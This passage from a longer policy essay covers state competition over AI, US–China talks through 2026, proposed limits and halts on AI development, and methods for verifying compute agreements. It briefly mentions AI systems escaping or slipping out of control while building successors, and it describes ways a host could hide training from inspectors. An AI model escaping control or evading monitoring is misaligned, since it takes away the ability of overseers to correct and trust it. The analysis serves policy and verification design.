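A government that cares about its people also has to protect human bodies, which are fragile. Two states might both have automated armies and factories, but one wants to keep its 50 million citizens alive, while the other has a ruler who cares only about the few hundred people in his bunker. If each can release a deadly pathogen, the ruler can threaten the first state much more than it can threaten him. The first state can't copy his strategy without ceasing to care about its citizens. It could reduce the disadvantage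 with vaccines and shelters, but paying for them would leave less money for defence.

Competitors can save time if they don't care whether values change. Suppose two states each need a month to build a new generation of AI, and each generation is 10 percent more capable than the last. One state puts each generation to work at once. The other spends two more weeks checking that the new system will still serve the aims in its constitution. After a year, the first state has built 12 generations and its AI is 3.1 times as capable as at the start, while the second has built eight and its AI is 2.1 times as capable. If the second state could do the checks in a day, it would fall only slightly behind.

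Some reckless actors can come out ahead even when most are ruined. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that if a technology speeds growth but is dangerous, the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety could get ahead. Suppose ten states each take up to five gambles, and each gamble has a 20 percent chance of ruining the state and otherwise doubles its power. On average, about three states survive all five gambles, each with 32 times its original power. A careful state that refused every gamble would be far less powerful than any of these survivors.

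Such gambles can also endanger bystanders. The ten states would take about 34 gambles in all, because a ruined state stops gambling. If each gamble also had a 1 percent chance of ruining the whole world, the combined chance of that would be about 29 percent. Careful states would then have reason to stop the others from gambling, as well as to fear falling behind.

### Whether competition can produce good values

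Millidge argues that competition produced human values, and so disputes the idea that it strips values away. A group whose members help one another can defeat people who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection and kindness. Anger at cheats made cooperation last. Cultures then turned these drives into general principles such as honour and justice. Millidge thinks a society of many AIs might develop similar values for the same reasons.

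He also doubts that fierce competition leaves only one kind of winner. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet they are extremely diverse. When one species spreads, others gain by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Similarly, states tend to unite against a power that threatens them all.

Millidge lists several conditions that cooperative values need in order to evolve. The parties need roughly equal power, something to gain from one another, and ways to communicate and to catch cheats. They have to meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. They must also have too little computing power to work out the best moment to betray someone in every case, which makes rules such as "do not steal" useful shortcuts. A superintelligence might not need these shortcuts. AIs could also differ greatly in power, or merge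 with one another instead of trading.

A few rival governments could meet many of these conditions, since they would deal with each other for decades and perhaps none could defeat all the rest. But a government and its own citizens would not meet the condition of equal power if AI did all the work and all the fighting. Competition might therefore lead governments to keep their promises to each other without giving them any reason to be kind to people at home.

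Commenters on Millidge's talk argued that machines might trade and form alliances without including humans, just as companies honour contracts, and that a world containing only companies would be dead. Another commenter distinguished real friendship from friendly behaviour that serves some other goal, and said that an agent that cooperates only because it is useful will betray its allies when cooperation stops being useful. Millidge agreed that competition does not always produce goodness, and that cooperation between AIs might leave people out.

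Carlsmith answers this kind of argument with a story about three fish. A small fish gives rise to a middle-sized fish, which can give rise to a big fish that will eat the middle-sized one. The middle-sized fish can be glad that the process got this far and still want it to stop. Humans can likewise be grateful to evolution without wanting it to replace them.

Markets are a more hopeful case, because firms compete to give people what they want. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that AI will not want to dominate anyone, because people select it for being useful, which pushes it towards submissiveness. This is somewhat reassuring about the AI's own motives, but a submissive system would obey a conqueror as readily as anyone else. Firms also respond to customers in proportion to how much they can spend, so if most people lost their income, firms would compete to please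 those who still had one.

Selection might also produce values that are neither humane nor worthless. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that selection favours aims pursued through intelligence, keeping options open and learning about the world. Carlsmith agrees that the winners of a very long contest would have to be brilliant to solve new problems and build spaceships. They might also be conscious, if any sufficiently sophisticated mind is. He is less hopeful that they would feel joy or be kind to the weak, and thinks the chance of a terrible result is too high to let competition run without limits.

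### Whether distance protects slower societies

Over very long periods, competition might extend into space, where some people expect defenders to have the advantage. If so, a peaceful society could keep its territory even if an aggressive neighbour grew faster. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes one argument for a defensive advantage, from an essay by Millidge. An invading ship has to slow down when it arrives, so it must carry fuel for braking, which takes extra energy to accelerate at launch. A ship travelling at half the speed of light, whose engine expels exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, would need about 240 tonnes of braking fuel for every tonne it delivered.

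The physics is disputed. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* lists nine objections to Millidge's essay, including that it gets the spreading of light wrong by ten orders of magnitude. It accepts, though, that the main conclusion may still hold. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought defence was about 80 percent likely to have the advantage, and so estimated that leaving power-maximisers alone would lose roughly 20 percent of the future's value.

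That estimate may be too low, because an advantage for defenders increases the reward for arriving first. Suppose two societies leave the same place for a star 10,000 light years away, one at half the speed of light and the other 1 percent faster. The faster one arrives 198 years earlier and can use that time to fortify. If societies can gain the extra 1 percent by burning resources wastefully, one that objects to the waste could lose nearly every star to a rival that accepts it.

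An obedient AI might not compete to expand into space. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that systems working for police forces, armies or companies might stay on Earth because their owners oppose expansion or their mandates do not cover it. A government could fix this by changing the mandate, if it noticed the problem in time.

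None of this does much to protect rival states on Earth, where a missile can cross an ocean in half an hour. It matters mainly if several powers survive long enough to spread beyond Earth, and then the most dangerous period would be before they left.

### Whether values could become fixed

Competition can only select among values that vary. If obedient AI lets a government pass its aims unchanged to every later generation of systems, the values that are influential at the start could remain so indefinitely. Past rulers couldn't rely on their aims lasting, because generals rebelled and colonies broke away, but an AI that never changed sides would remove much of that problem.

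One writer estimates a more than 30 percent chance that competition will keep shaping values indefinitely. Keeping values fixed has drawbacks, so actors who don't insist on it may expand faster. Some of history's most influential countries planted colonies that later broke away, and the most powerful societies today are not those that police their members' beliefs most strictly. Even a single world government would contain ministries and companies that competed with one another.

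Controllable superintelligence makes fixed values more likely than ever, at least if checking each new system takes few resources. But it fixes only what the AI obeys, and the people who give the orders will still grow old, change their minds and lose office, unless they use AI to prevent that too. Keeping values fixed is also good only if the values themselves are good. Carlsmith thinks present morality is incoherent and badly applied, and he would not want anyone to preserve it forever.

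### The danger in limiting competition

If some values have a lasting advantage and the others aren't locked in, the remaining option is to restrict competition. Carlsmith considers bans on creating agents that value only power, and limits on reproduction, military build-up, technological progress and the settlement of space. Someone would have to enforce these rules everywhere and foresee how actors might get round them. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

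The enforcer might turn into a totalitarian state. It could also be incompetent, protecting whoever already held power, as guilds and monopolies have done, with no rival to expose its mistakes. Carlsmith warns that people who call for more central control tend to imagine their favourite version of it and may get a much worse one. He also doubts that anyone could suppress selection completely, because it operates inside every institution as well as between states.

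He still concludes that the best futures probably require substantial limits on competition, at least where power-maximisers are concerned. Capitalist countries already forbid firms to compete by violence but let them compete on price, and rival powers could similarly restrict only a few dangerous activities. If only a narrow set of values would win an open contest, stopping them would take less control.

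Suppose a state that wants only to grow has 1 percent of the world's industry, and its industry doubles every year relative to everyone else's. Its share would be 4 percent after two years, 24 percent after five, and more than half before the end of the seventh. A coalition might contain it with sanctions in the second year, but could need a major war by the sixth. Acting early requires less force but more surveillance, because the coalition would have to judge the state's aims before its size made them obvious. The coalition's members would also have a selfish reason to call any fast-growing competitor a danger.

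## Choosing what rival powers should agree to limit

Rival powers could agree to limit their competition without a world government to enforce the agreement. They could keep AI out of certain jobs, cap the computing power used for it, or stop developing it for a time. They could also agree in advance how to share what it produces. Stronger limits would prevent more kinds of disaster but would require giving up more, and the leader and the follower would seldom sacrifice equally. Some limits also make much less sense if AI reliably obeys.

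### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The American and Chinese governments recognised in November 2023 that they should hold formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the meeting ended without a joint statement, a shared project or any new rules. At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their affirmation did not provide for inspections or cover any other weapon.

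The subject came back under President Trump in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the talks the narrow purpose of keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. Semafor reported that some sceptics thought even this could backfire.

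After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the talks are not limited to systems better than the best people. Both governments announced the channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In China's account of the summit, Xi proposed continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

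The White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington might regard that as an incident to report or as a crime for the lab to deal with.

The next exchange was due by November, and the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's official account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; 杨 and 王, 2026), Xi calls on the two countries to communicate more, guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump names superintelligence as an area for closer cooperation. The account does not mention military decisions or a session of the new dialogue.

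Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set AI safety rules together, as quoted in Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026).

The account of the military understanding comes from Bessent, who gave it on television on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him wording it three ways: people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

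The first version would require a person to take part in each decision, though an officer who approved a target every 86 seconds might count as taking part. Under the last, a president could personally launch a campaign and let AI choose every target for the next month. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but its standard was human control, which is stricter than involvement. American commanders already say that people make the final decision on every strike, so the understanding may not require them to change anything.

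The incident channel is still worth having. It would require very little of either side, and it addresses the danger that one government mistakes an accident for an attack, which obedient AI does not remove. But a call between leaders takes time, and two AI systems that respond to each other every ten minutes could turn a clash into a war before officials had found out whom to call.

Advisers disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls and arms-control-style negotiation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects more, though still no single treaty. It foresees technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures emerging over at least one to two years,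 beginning with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said in September that dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

### Limits on what AI may do

The next step up would let each power build any AI it liked but forbid it to give AI certain jobs. States have accepted comparable limits on weapons. One protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned most of their intermediate-range missiles, which were considered destabilising because they gave little warning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites both cases as precedents.

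Short warning times also make delegated command dangerous, so rivals could agree on a minimum time for human decisions. Suppose the leader's AI can prepare a strike in one minute and the follower's takes ten. If both must then give an officer 30 minutes to consider it, the totals become 31 and 40 minutes. The leader goes from being ten times as fast as the follower to about 1.3 times as fast. Rules that slow both sides therefore remove most of the leader's speed advantage, while the follower gives up much less.

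The leader might accept a half-hour delay if it feared an accidental war more than it valued speed, but it would probably insist on exceptions. An AI that shoots down incoming missiles is useless if it has to wait half an hour, so a workable rule might apply only to strikes on another state's territory.

Nuclear command raises the same problem of where to draw the line. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, partly because AI might bring benefits there. It favours red lines that both sides can accept. For example, they might let AI sift radar data for signs of a launch but forbid it to recommend a response.

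Limits of this kind make more sense, if anything, once AI is controllable. A system that cannot be trusted to obey might break a limit even if its government had promised to keep it. An obedient system will follow or break a ban on designing pathogens according to its principal's orders, so the agreement has to restrain only the principals.

Rivals could also limit the use of AI to do AI research, to reduce the risk that one of them turns a short lead into a decisive one. If research ran at ten times today's pace, a seven-month lag would amount to nearly six years of progress at today's pace. If both sides agreed to go no faster than twice today's pace, the same lag would amount to at most 14 months. The leader would give up its best chance of pulling far ahead, and the follower would give up a possible way to catch up.

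One reason for such a limit is that people might lose control as AI systems build their successors. Reliable control would remove that reason, but one power could still come to dominate the others, and a government that did not fear its own AI would be more willing to let it start building successors. The limit would be hard to apply because the same chips can run AI research and serve customers. Scher and colleagues warn that once an AI can automate much of AI development, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new models, which is more invasive.

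### Limits on computing power

An agreement could cap the computing power used to train any one model, or the total each country owns. The cap on training matters most while AI might disobey, because one sufficiently capable model could escape and do damage. Once AI obeys, the cap on the total matters more, because it limits how many AI workers and military planners each state can run.

Rivals that cap total computing power must also agree on how much each side may have. Suppose the leader has nine units and the follower has one, which is roughly the position of the United States and China today. A freeze would preserve the leader's advantage indefinitely, so the follower would have little reason to sign. Equal ceilings would force the leader either to scrap most of its computing power or to stop adding more until the follower caught up.

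They could instead let each side add one unit a year. The totals would be 14 and six after five years, and 18 and ten after nine. The leader would stay ahead, but its advantage would shrink from 9:1 to less than 2:1, slowly enough for each side to see how the other behaved.

A follower that accepts a lower limit while it is weak may want a higher one once it has grown. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan chose to limit their largest warships in a ratio of 5:5:3, and the treaty named the ships they had to scrap. It reduced their fleets, but Japan came to resent the ratio and left the treaty system at the end of 1936.

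The leader could also offer the follower chips in return for its consent. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby has suggested that Washington consider loosening its export controls in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. The consultant Paul Triolo doubts that serious safety talks can survive tighter controls. But selling chips gives the follower more of what the agreement is supposed to limit, and the follower could break its promise more easily than the leader could take the chips back.

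In November, however, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent also said that China had ordered few H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own, AsiaOne reported. If so, the United States would have to offer better chips than the H200 to get much in return.

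### A halt to development

MIRI's draft would stop progress toward superintelligence altogether. Scher and colleagues measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, known as FLOP. Their proposed rules are:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without a report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with advance approval, monitoring and approved techniques |
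| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The 10²⁴ limit is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-R1, at about four times the limit. People could keep using these models but could not improve them much. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

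The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. A cluster of exactly 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and would need around two years to reach the banned level.

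The United States and China would begin as the only members of an executive council. Both would have to agree to any new decision, and either could veto the technical body. On-site inspectors from both countries would also have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing. China would have the same formal power as the United States, despite having far fewer chips. Other states would be expected to join, and those that refused could not buy or own chips suitable for building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want wide membership because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by just the United States and China might gain perhaps a couple of years.

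The most controversial part is a ban on research into better AI methods. The operations needed to reach a given level of capability have been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² after about four years and two months, and anyone could then train it without reporting it. A single discovery can also save years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold. If the aim is to stop progress, the case for banning research is strong, because a cap on computing power alone would restrict less each year.

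Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would forgo useful technology, impose costs on industry, expose sensitive information to inspectors and give up the American lead. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but reply that the present course is worse because it could put an aligned superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This is a fair argument against an unregulated race, but a weaker reply to people who prefer lighter rules, such as limits on use, which would need less surveillance of scientists.

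Most of the case for the halt also depends on the risk of losing control. Scher and colleagues say that humanity could probably survive the other dangers, including war and misuse. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so the ban would also cover an obedient system. But their conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agreement that the methods work. Governments that had met those conditions might still want time to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and instability between states, and the draft allows them to make that a condition too.

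If AI is already controllable, people would lose more from a halt, because they would be giving up benefits they could safely have. One argument for a halt would also be weaker. Scher and colleagues oppose waiting and pausing later because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, and training one such model might be fatal. If every model obeys, training one that is slightly too capable is less likely to be fatal, although it could still give one owner a decisive lead.

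A halt would also limit delegation less than it appears to. It would prevent rivals from handing decisions to systems far cleverer than today's, but they could still hand many decisions to the models they already have. Armies could keep using those models to pick targets, and firms could keep replacing staff with them.

### Slowing down, then stopping, then starting again

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is designed to keep more of the benefits. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, offers the scenario as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the United States and China make a deal in 2029, backed by inspections and penalties. AI keeps improving under the deal, but more slowly, until it matches the top human experts in 2035. Development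 then pauses until 2040.

Plan A holds back progress in algorithms and lets computing power grow, so most of the improvement comes from more and better chips. A contributor to the scenario would prefer heavy restrictions on chips and freer research, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Restricting chips is easier to enforce, but it would also limit how much people could use the AI they already had. Plan A would let them run many more copies of it.

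The plan allows unprecedented economic growth, since even today's AI could support years of it given enough data centres. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers". Critics who want faster progress reject the plan's assumption that superintelligence would otherwise be disastrous. Semafor's reviewer liked the plan's optimism but compared it to a fairy tale, because leaders would have to put aside politics and greed.

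Another disagreement is over whether AI research should be public. Plan A would require AI researchers to publish their ideas, so that neither the American nor the Chinese government could get far ahead in secret. One critic fears that somebody would then publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict such knowledge, as they do with nuclear weapons. But if officials from the two countries watched each other's laboratories under those restrictions, both governments would still learn of the method, and either could use it secretly. Restricting publication would keep the method from everyone else, including terrorists and small firms, but it would not by itself keep the agreement between the two governments stable.

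Safety would be a much weaker reason for the five-year pause if the control problem had been solved by 2035, though the pause might still be useful for negotiating what happens after 2040. During the pause, AI as good as the best experts could run most of a ministry or a general staff, and freezing capability would not limit how many copies a government used. Rivals would need separate limits on how much command they give to AI, or they might spend the pause handing decisions over to it even though its capability was no longer improving.

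### Whether restraint gives up a lead worth having

The political objection in Washington to agreeing limits is that the United States is winning. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown the same month, but also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Bessent has called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

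If nobody is sure of controlling superintelligence, a leader can use its lead to work on safety. A country that is eight months ahead can spend up to eight months on extra testing and still finish first. An agreement can provide far more time. Plan A's deal would delay superintelligence by ten years, so a leader that mainly wanted time for safety would do better with the agreement, provided its rival kept to it.

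Control changes this calculation because the leader no longer needs time to make its AI safe. By entering a long agreement, it would give up power, possibly a lot of it. If China kept building factories during a deal that ran from 2029 to 2040, it could erase the entire American lead in chips, which Dan Wang puts at a decade or more. The critics are right that the rivalry would continue during a pause in AI development.

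The leader could answer this by also negotiating limits on chip production, or by insisting on a ratio in its favour. When valuing its lead, it should count only the part it could turn into a lasting advantage. A lead is worth much less against a rival whose nuclear forces can survive an attack, and a bid for dominance might start a war. Even so, some American governments would judge the lead worth keeping, and they are more likely to sign if they receive something in exchange for giving it up.

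### Dividing what superintelligence produces

An agreement could offer each side a guaranteed part of the gains, which would reduce both the reward for winning and the fear of losing. Suppose the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning a race outright and the follower has a 30 percent chance. The prize is worth 100, but the race destroys 20 of it. On average, the leader gets 56 from racing and the follower gets 24. Any peaceful division that gives the leader between 56 and 76 is therefore better for both than racing.

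The range is much wider if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose a government values a share by its square root, so that getting four times as much makes it only twice as well off. The leader should then prefer a certain 40 to its 70 percent chance of getting 80, and the follower should accept anything above about seven. Governments might well value wealth this way. If AI made the world economy 100 times as large, a tenth of it would be ten times what the world produces today. They are less likely to value power this way, because one side's security often depends on having more power than the other.

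**A joint project.** The rivals could build superintelligence together. Neither would then get it first, and they could design the system to accept major orders only when both governments approve them. This would work only if the system can be controlled. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for ending the halt they propose. The leader would have to share its methods and lose its head start. The follower would give up the chance to build its own system and rely on a project that the leader's engineers understood better.

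Requiring both governments to agree would also produce deadlock. If a dispute over Taiwan stopped them from giving the system any orders, each would be tempted to build its own. The first attempt at something similar failed because the two sides disagreed about which step should come first. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority, but would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The state leading in superintelligence might likewise offer to merge its programme only after inspections had begun, and the state behind might refuse inspections until the merger had happened.

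**Shared access.** In a simpler arrangement, the leader would build the system and sell or give other countries access to it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set a precedent by promising its members the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. The leader would keep its weights and laboratories, so it would give up much less than in a joint project. The follower's hospitals and factories would get the benefits without the follower having to pay for a race.

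But the follower would depend on a system that obeys its rival. The leader could cut off access in a crisis, or order the system to give slightly worse advice to the follower's generals. Better control makes the second risk worse, because a perfectly obedient system would carry out such an order. The follower could ask for its own copy of the weights and enough chips to run it. That would remove much of the dependence but also give the follower its own superintelligence, which the leader may have wanted the agreement to prevent.

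**Guaranteed shares.** The rivals could also leave development to whoever is ahead and promise each other fixed shares of the results, such as a percentage of AI profits or rights to energy and materials in space. A country entitled to a fifth of the sun's energy would have more than 200 million times as much as the whole Earth receives from it today. At that scale, even a small share would be enough for almost any purpose except dominating others.

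The weakness is that a leader could stop paying once it had won. The follower would therefore be wise to prefer a smaller share it could defend to a larger one the leader could withhold. For example, it might ask for a fixed proportion of the world's chips to be on its own territory, and for the right to keep nuclear forces that could survive an attack. The leader would give up more by granting these shares of power than by paying money, because it could no longer dominate the follower even if it later changed its mind.

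A deal between two governments could also leave out almost everyone else. If Washington and Beijing divided the gains from superintelligence, other countries might get nothing, and neither government would have to pass on its share to its own people. Negotiators could set aside part of the gains for other countries and part for direct payments to individuals. But both governments would have to agree to this, and a ruler who expected to rely less on citizens' work would have less reason to give them an income the state did not control.

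## Checking that a rival keeps the agreement

A government is more likely to keep to a limit on AI if it expects to find out when its rival breaks it. Checks can deter cheating without catching every violation. In the worked example of two states deciding whether to delegate, a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat in time was enough to remove the gain from cheating. For an agreement on computing power, each side would declare its chips and data centres, and inspectors would count the chips and monitor how their owners used them. Both governments would also search for undeclared sites and protect people who reported violations.

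### Declaring and counting chips

Inspectors with access to a site can count its chips and also measure its computing power, for example in operations per second, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes.

A declaration would list every large data centre with its location, owner, and the number and type of its chips. The other side could compare this list with sales records. Under Plan A, auditors from both countries would work in the chip factories, such as TSMC's in Taiwan and SMIC's in China, and make sure every new chip went to a licensed data centre.

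The plan's designers think they could also trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario. Most of these chips are in enormous buildings that can use a whole power plant's output, and customer records should lead to many of the others. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large sites that governments could declare. Both estimates come from people who favour the plan, and nobody has attempted such a census. The group's own range is wide, with only 0.1 percent unmonitored at the optimistic end.

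Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose the owner of a site has secretly moved 1 percent of its declared chips elsewhere. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 0.1 percent are missing, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

An owner could try to cheat by copying serial numbers onto broken chips, claiming that missing chips had burned out, or moving the same chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors. Inspectors could respond by testing the chips, asking for the remains of burned-out ones, and visiting several sites on the same day. They could also compare the chip count with the electricity bill. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, and an owner whose site draws 200 megawatts would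 have to explain the extra 50.

The count reveals how much computing power the host has and where that power is located, which a rival's generals could use to choose targets.

### Telling training from ordinary use

An agreement that stopped development would probably still let people use existing models. The same chips can do both training and inference, which means running a finished model. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban large training runs, want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers can build monitoring devices that the host can't tamper with.

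**Power meters.** Inspectors could detect AI training from a site's power use. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Chips that answer customers' requests usually have no common rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows the rhythm even when it drifts. Inspectors could clamp their own meter to the incoming cable, so they wouldn't have to trust the owner's equipment. The meter would need to take only two readings a second.

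In simulations of a site hiding nothing, the software recognised at least 96 percent of five-minute periods of training and wrongly flagged 1 percent of periods without training. At that rate, a site doing no training would set off about three false alarms over the 288 periods in a day. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combined the periods into a single judgement about each run, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent.

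They also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked well was varying the amount of work between exchanges so much that the rhythm blurred. The best version hid 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but after a day the software had still caught 87 percent of the runs. Nearly all the remaining runs would have escaped however long anyone watched. In a small test on a real chip, training with the rhythm hidden this way took 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

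Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre. It detects a rhythm rather than training, so some regular but innocent work would also trigger it. Kimpson and colleagues cite two other tests from 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp put a very fast probe on a processor's power cables and told training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari used sensors inside the chips and reached 98.2 percent, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them.

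Power meters are much worse at showing how much work the chips have done. The energy an operation takes depends partly on the number format, so an owner could do the declared work with less energy than inspectors expect and use the saved electricity for secret work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured the problem on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because the hidden work may use a faster format. Under the strictest conditions they considered, which included rerunning the declared work, the amount that could not be ruled out fell to 5.9 percent.

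Inspectors could also make secret training too slow to be worthwhile by limiting how fast racks of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together have to send one another corrections to its parameters, and for a model with a trillion parameters, each full set of corrections is about a terabyte. A rack that is answering customers needs to send and receive only a few megabytes a second.

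Plan A would therefore remove the fast network between racks. One reviewer of the plan also suggests capping the remaining links at about 10 megabytes a second, so that sending a terabyte would take 28 hours. A cheat could compress the corrections that racks exchange during training. With the compression used for one 72-billion-parameter model, the chips would spend about 46 minutes sending the results of every five minutes of training, which would make training roughly ten times slower. There is little evidence on how well such methods work across thousands of racks. A cap is one of the easier measures to accept because it reveals almost nothing about the host's work.

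**Memory wipes.** A patient cheat could train on each rack separately and store the results there until it could send them. Regularly wiping the racks' memory would prevent this, but the host would have to prove that it had wiped everything. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes a way to prove this. The inspector sends a short code, from which the rack has to calculate enough numbers to fill its whole memory. The inspector then asks for numbers from random locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each answer, which is too little time to recalculate them. If the rack has kept something else in its memory, some of the numbers will be missing.

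The firm tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Scaling up from its results, it estimates that a wipe would take 43 minutes for a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, or about 24 hours if it included the tray's disks. A daily wipe would take 3 percent of the tray's time without the disks but would leave no time for work with them, so a data centre that needed daily wipes would probably have to keep its disks outside the racks.

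**Recomputing samples.** Inspectors can also check the answers the chips produce. The host registers the models it is allowed to run, and a device on the network cable records all data entering and leaving the racks. Inspectors then pick some recorded answers at random and run the same inputs through the registered model again. If the results don't match, the racks were doing something other than running that model.

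A mismatch can also occur without cheating, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations affects the last digits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a second computer can exactly reproduce the answers of Nvidia systems without slowing those systems down. The host must record details such as the exact weights and how many requests the chips processed together, and its software must avoid one class of operations.

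Recomputing a random sample of answers takes only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, however large the site is. If a host falsified 1 percent of its answers, 500 random checks would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one false answer. A match shows that the registered model produced that answer, but the chips could still have been training between answers. Recomputation therefore works best alongside meters, network limits and memory wipes.

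The inspectors and the host also have to agree on who should own the computer that repeats the work. If the inspectors own it, the host has to load its models and its customers' messages onto their machine. Engineers could limit the machine's outside connection to about a kilobit a second. A trillion-parameter model would then take 250 years to leak, but a page describing a new training method would take about half a minute. If the host owns the computer, its secrets are safer, but the inspectors can't be sure what program it ran.

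A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this choice by showing mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret parts. In one small experiment, producing the proof took more than a million times as long as the calculation. That might still be practical for a tiny random sample of answers. Another weakness, cited by Kimpson and colleagues, is that a "hollow" model can pass some of these proofs with little computation.

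### What is ready to use

Both sides also need to trust the record of what went in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a secure gateway on the link between a data centre and the outside world that would capture all the traffic for later checks. It is a schematic design. The other methods are at different stages:

| Method | What it can show | What it may expose | State at the end of 2026 |
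|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing power a site has | The site's size and location | Possible now |
| Power meter | Whether chips are training together | How busy the site is | Meters exist, detection tested in simulation |
| Capped links between racks | That large-scale training would be slow | Very little | Proposed |
| Memory wipes | That racks have kept no hidden progress | Very little | Tested on small systems |
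| Recomputing samples | That registered models produced the answers | Models and messages, if inspectors own the computer | Pilot being built |
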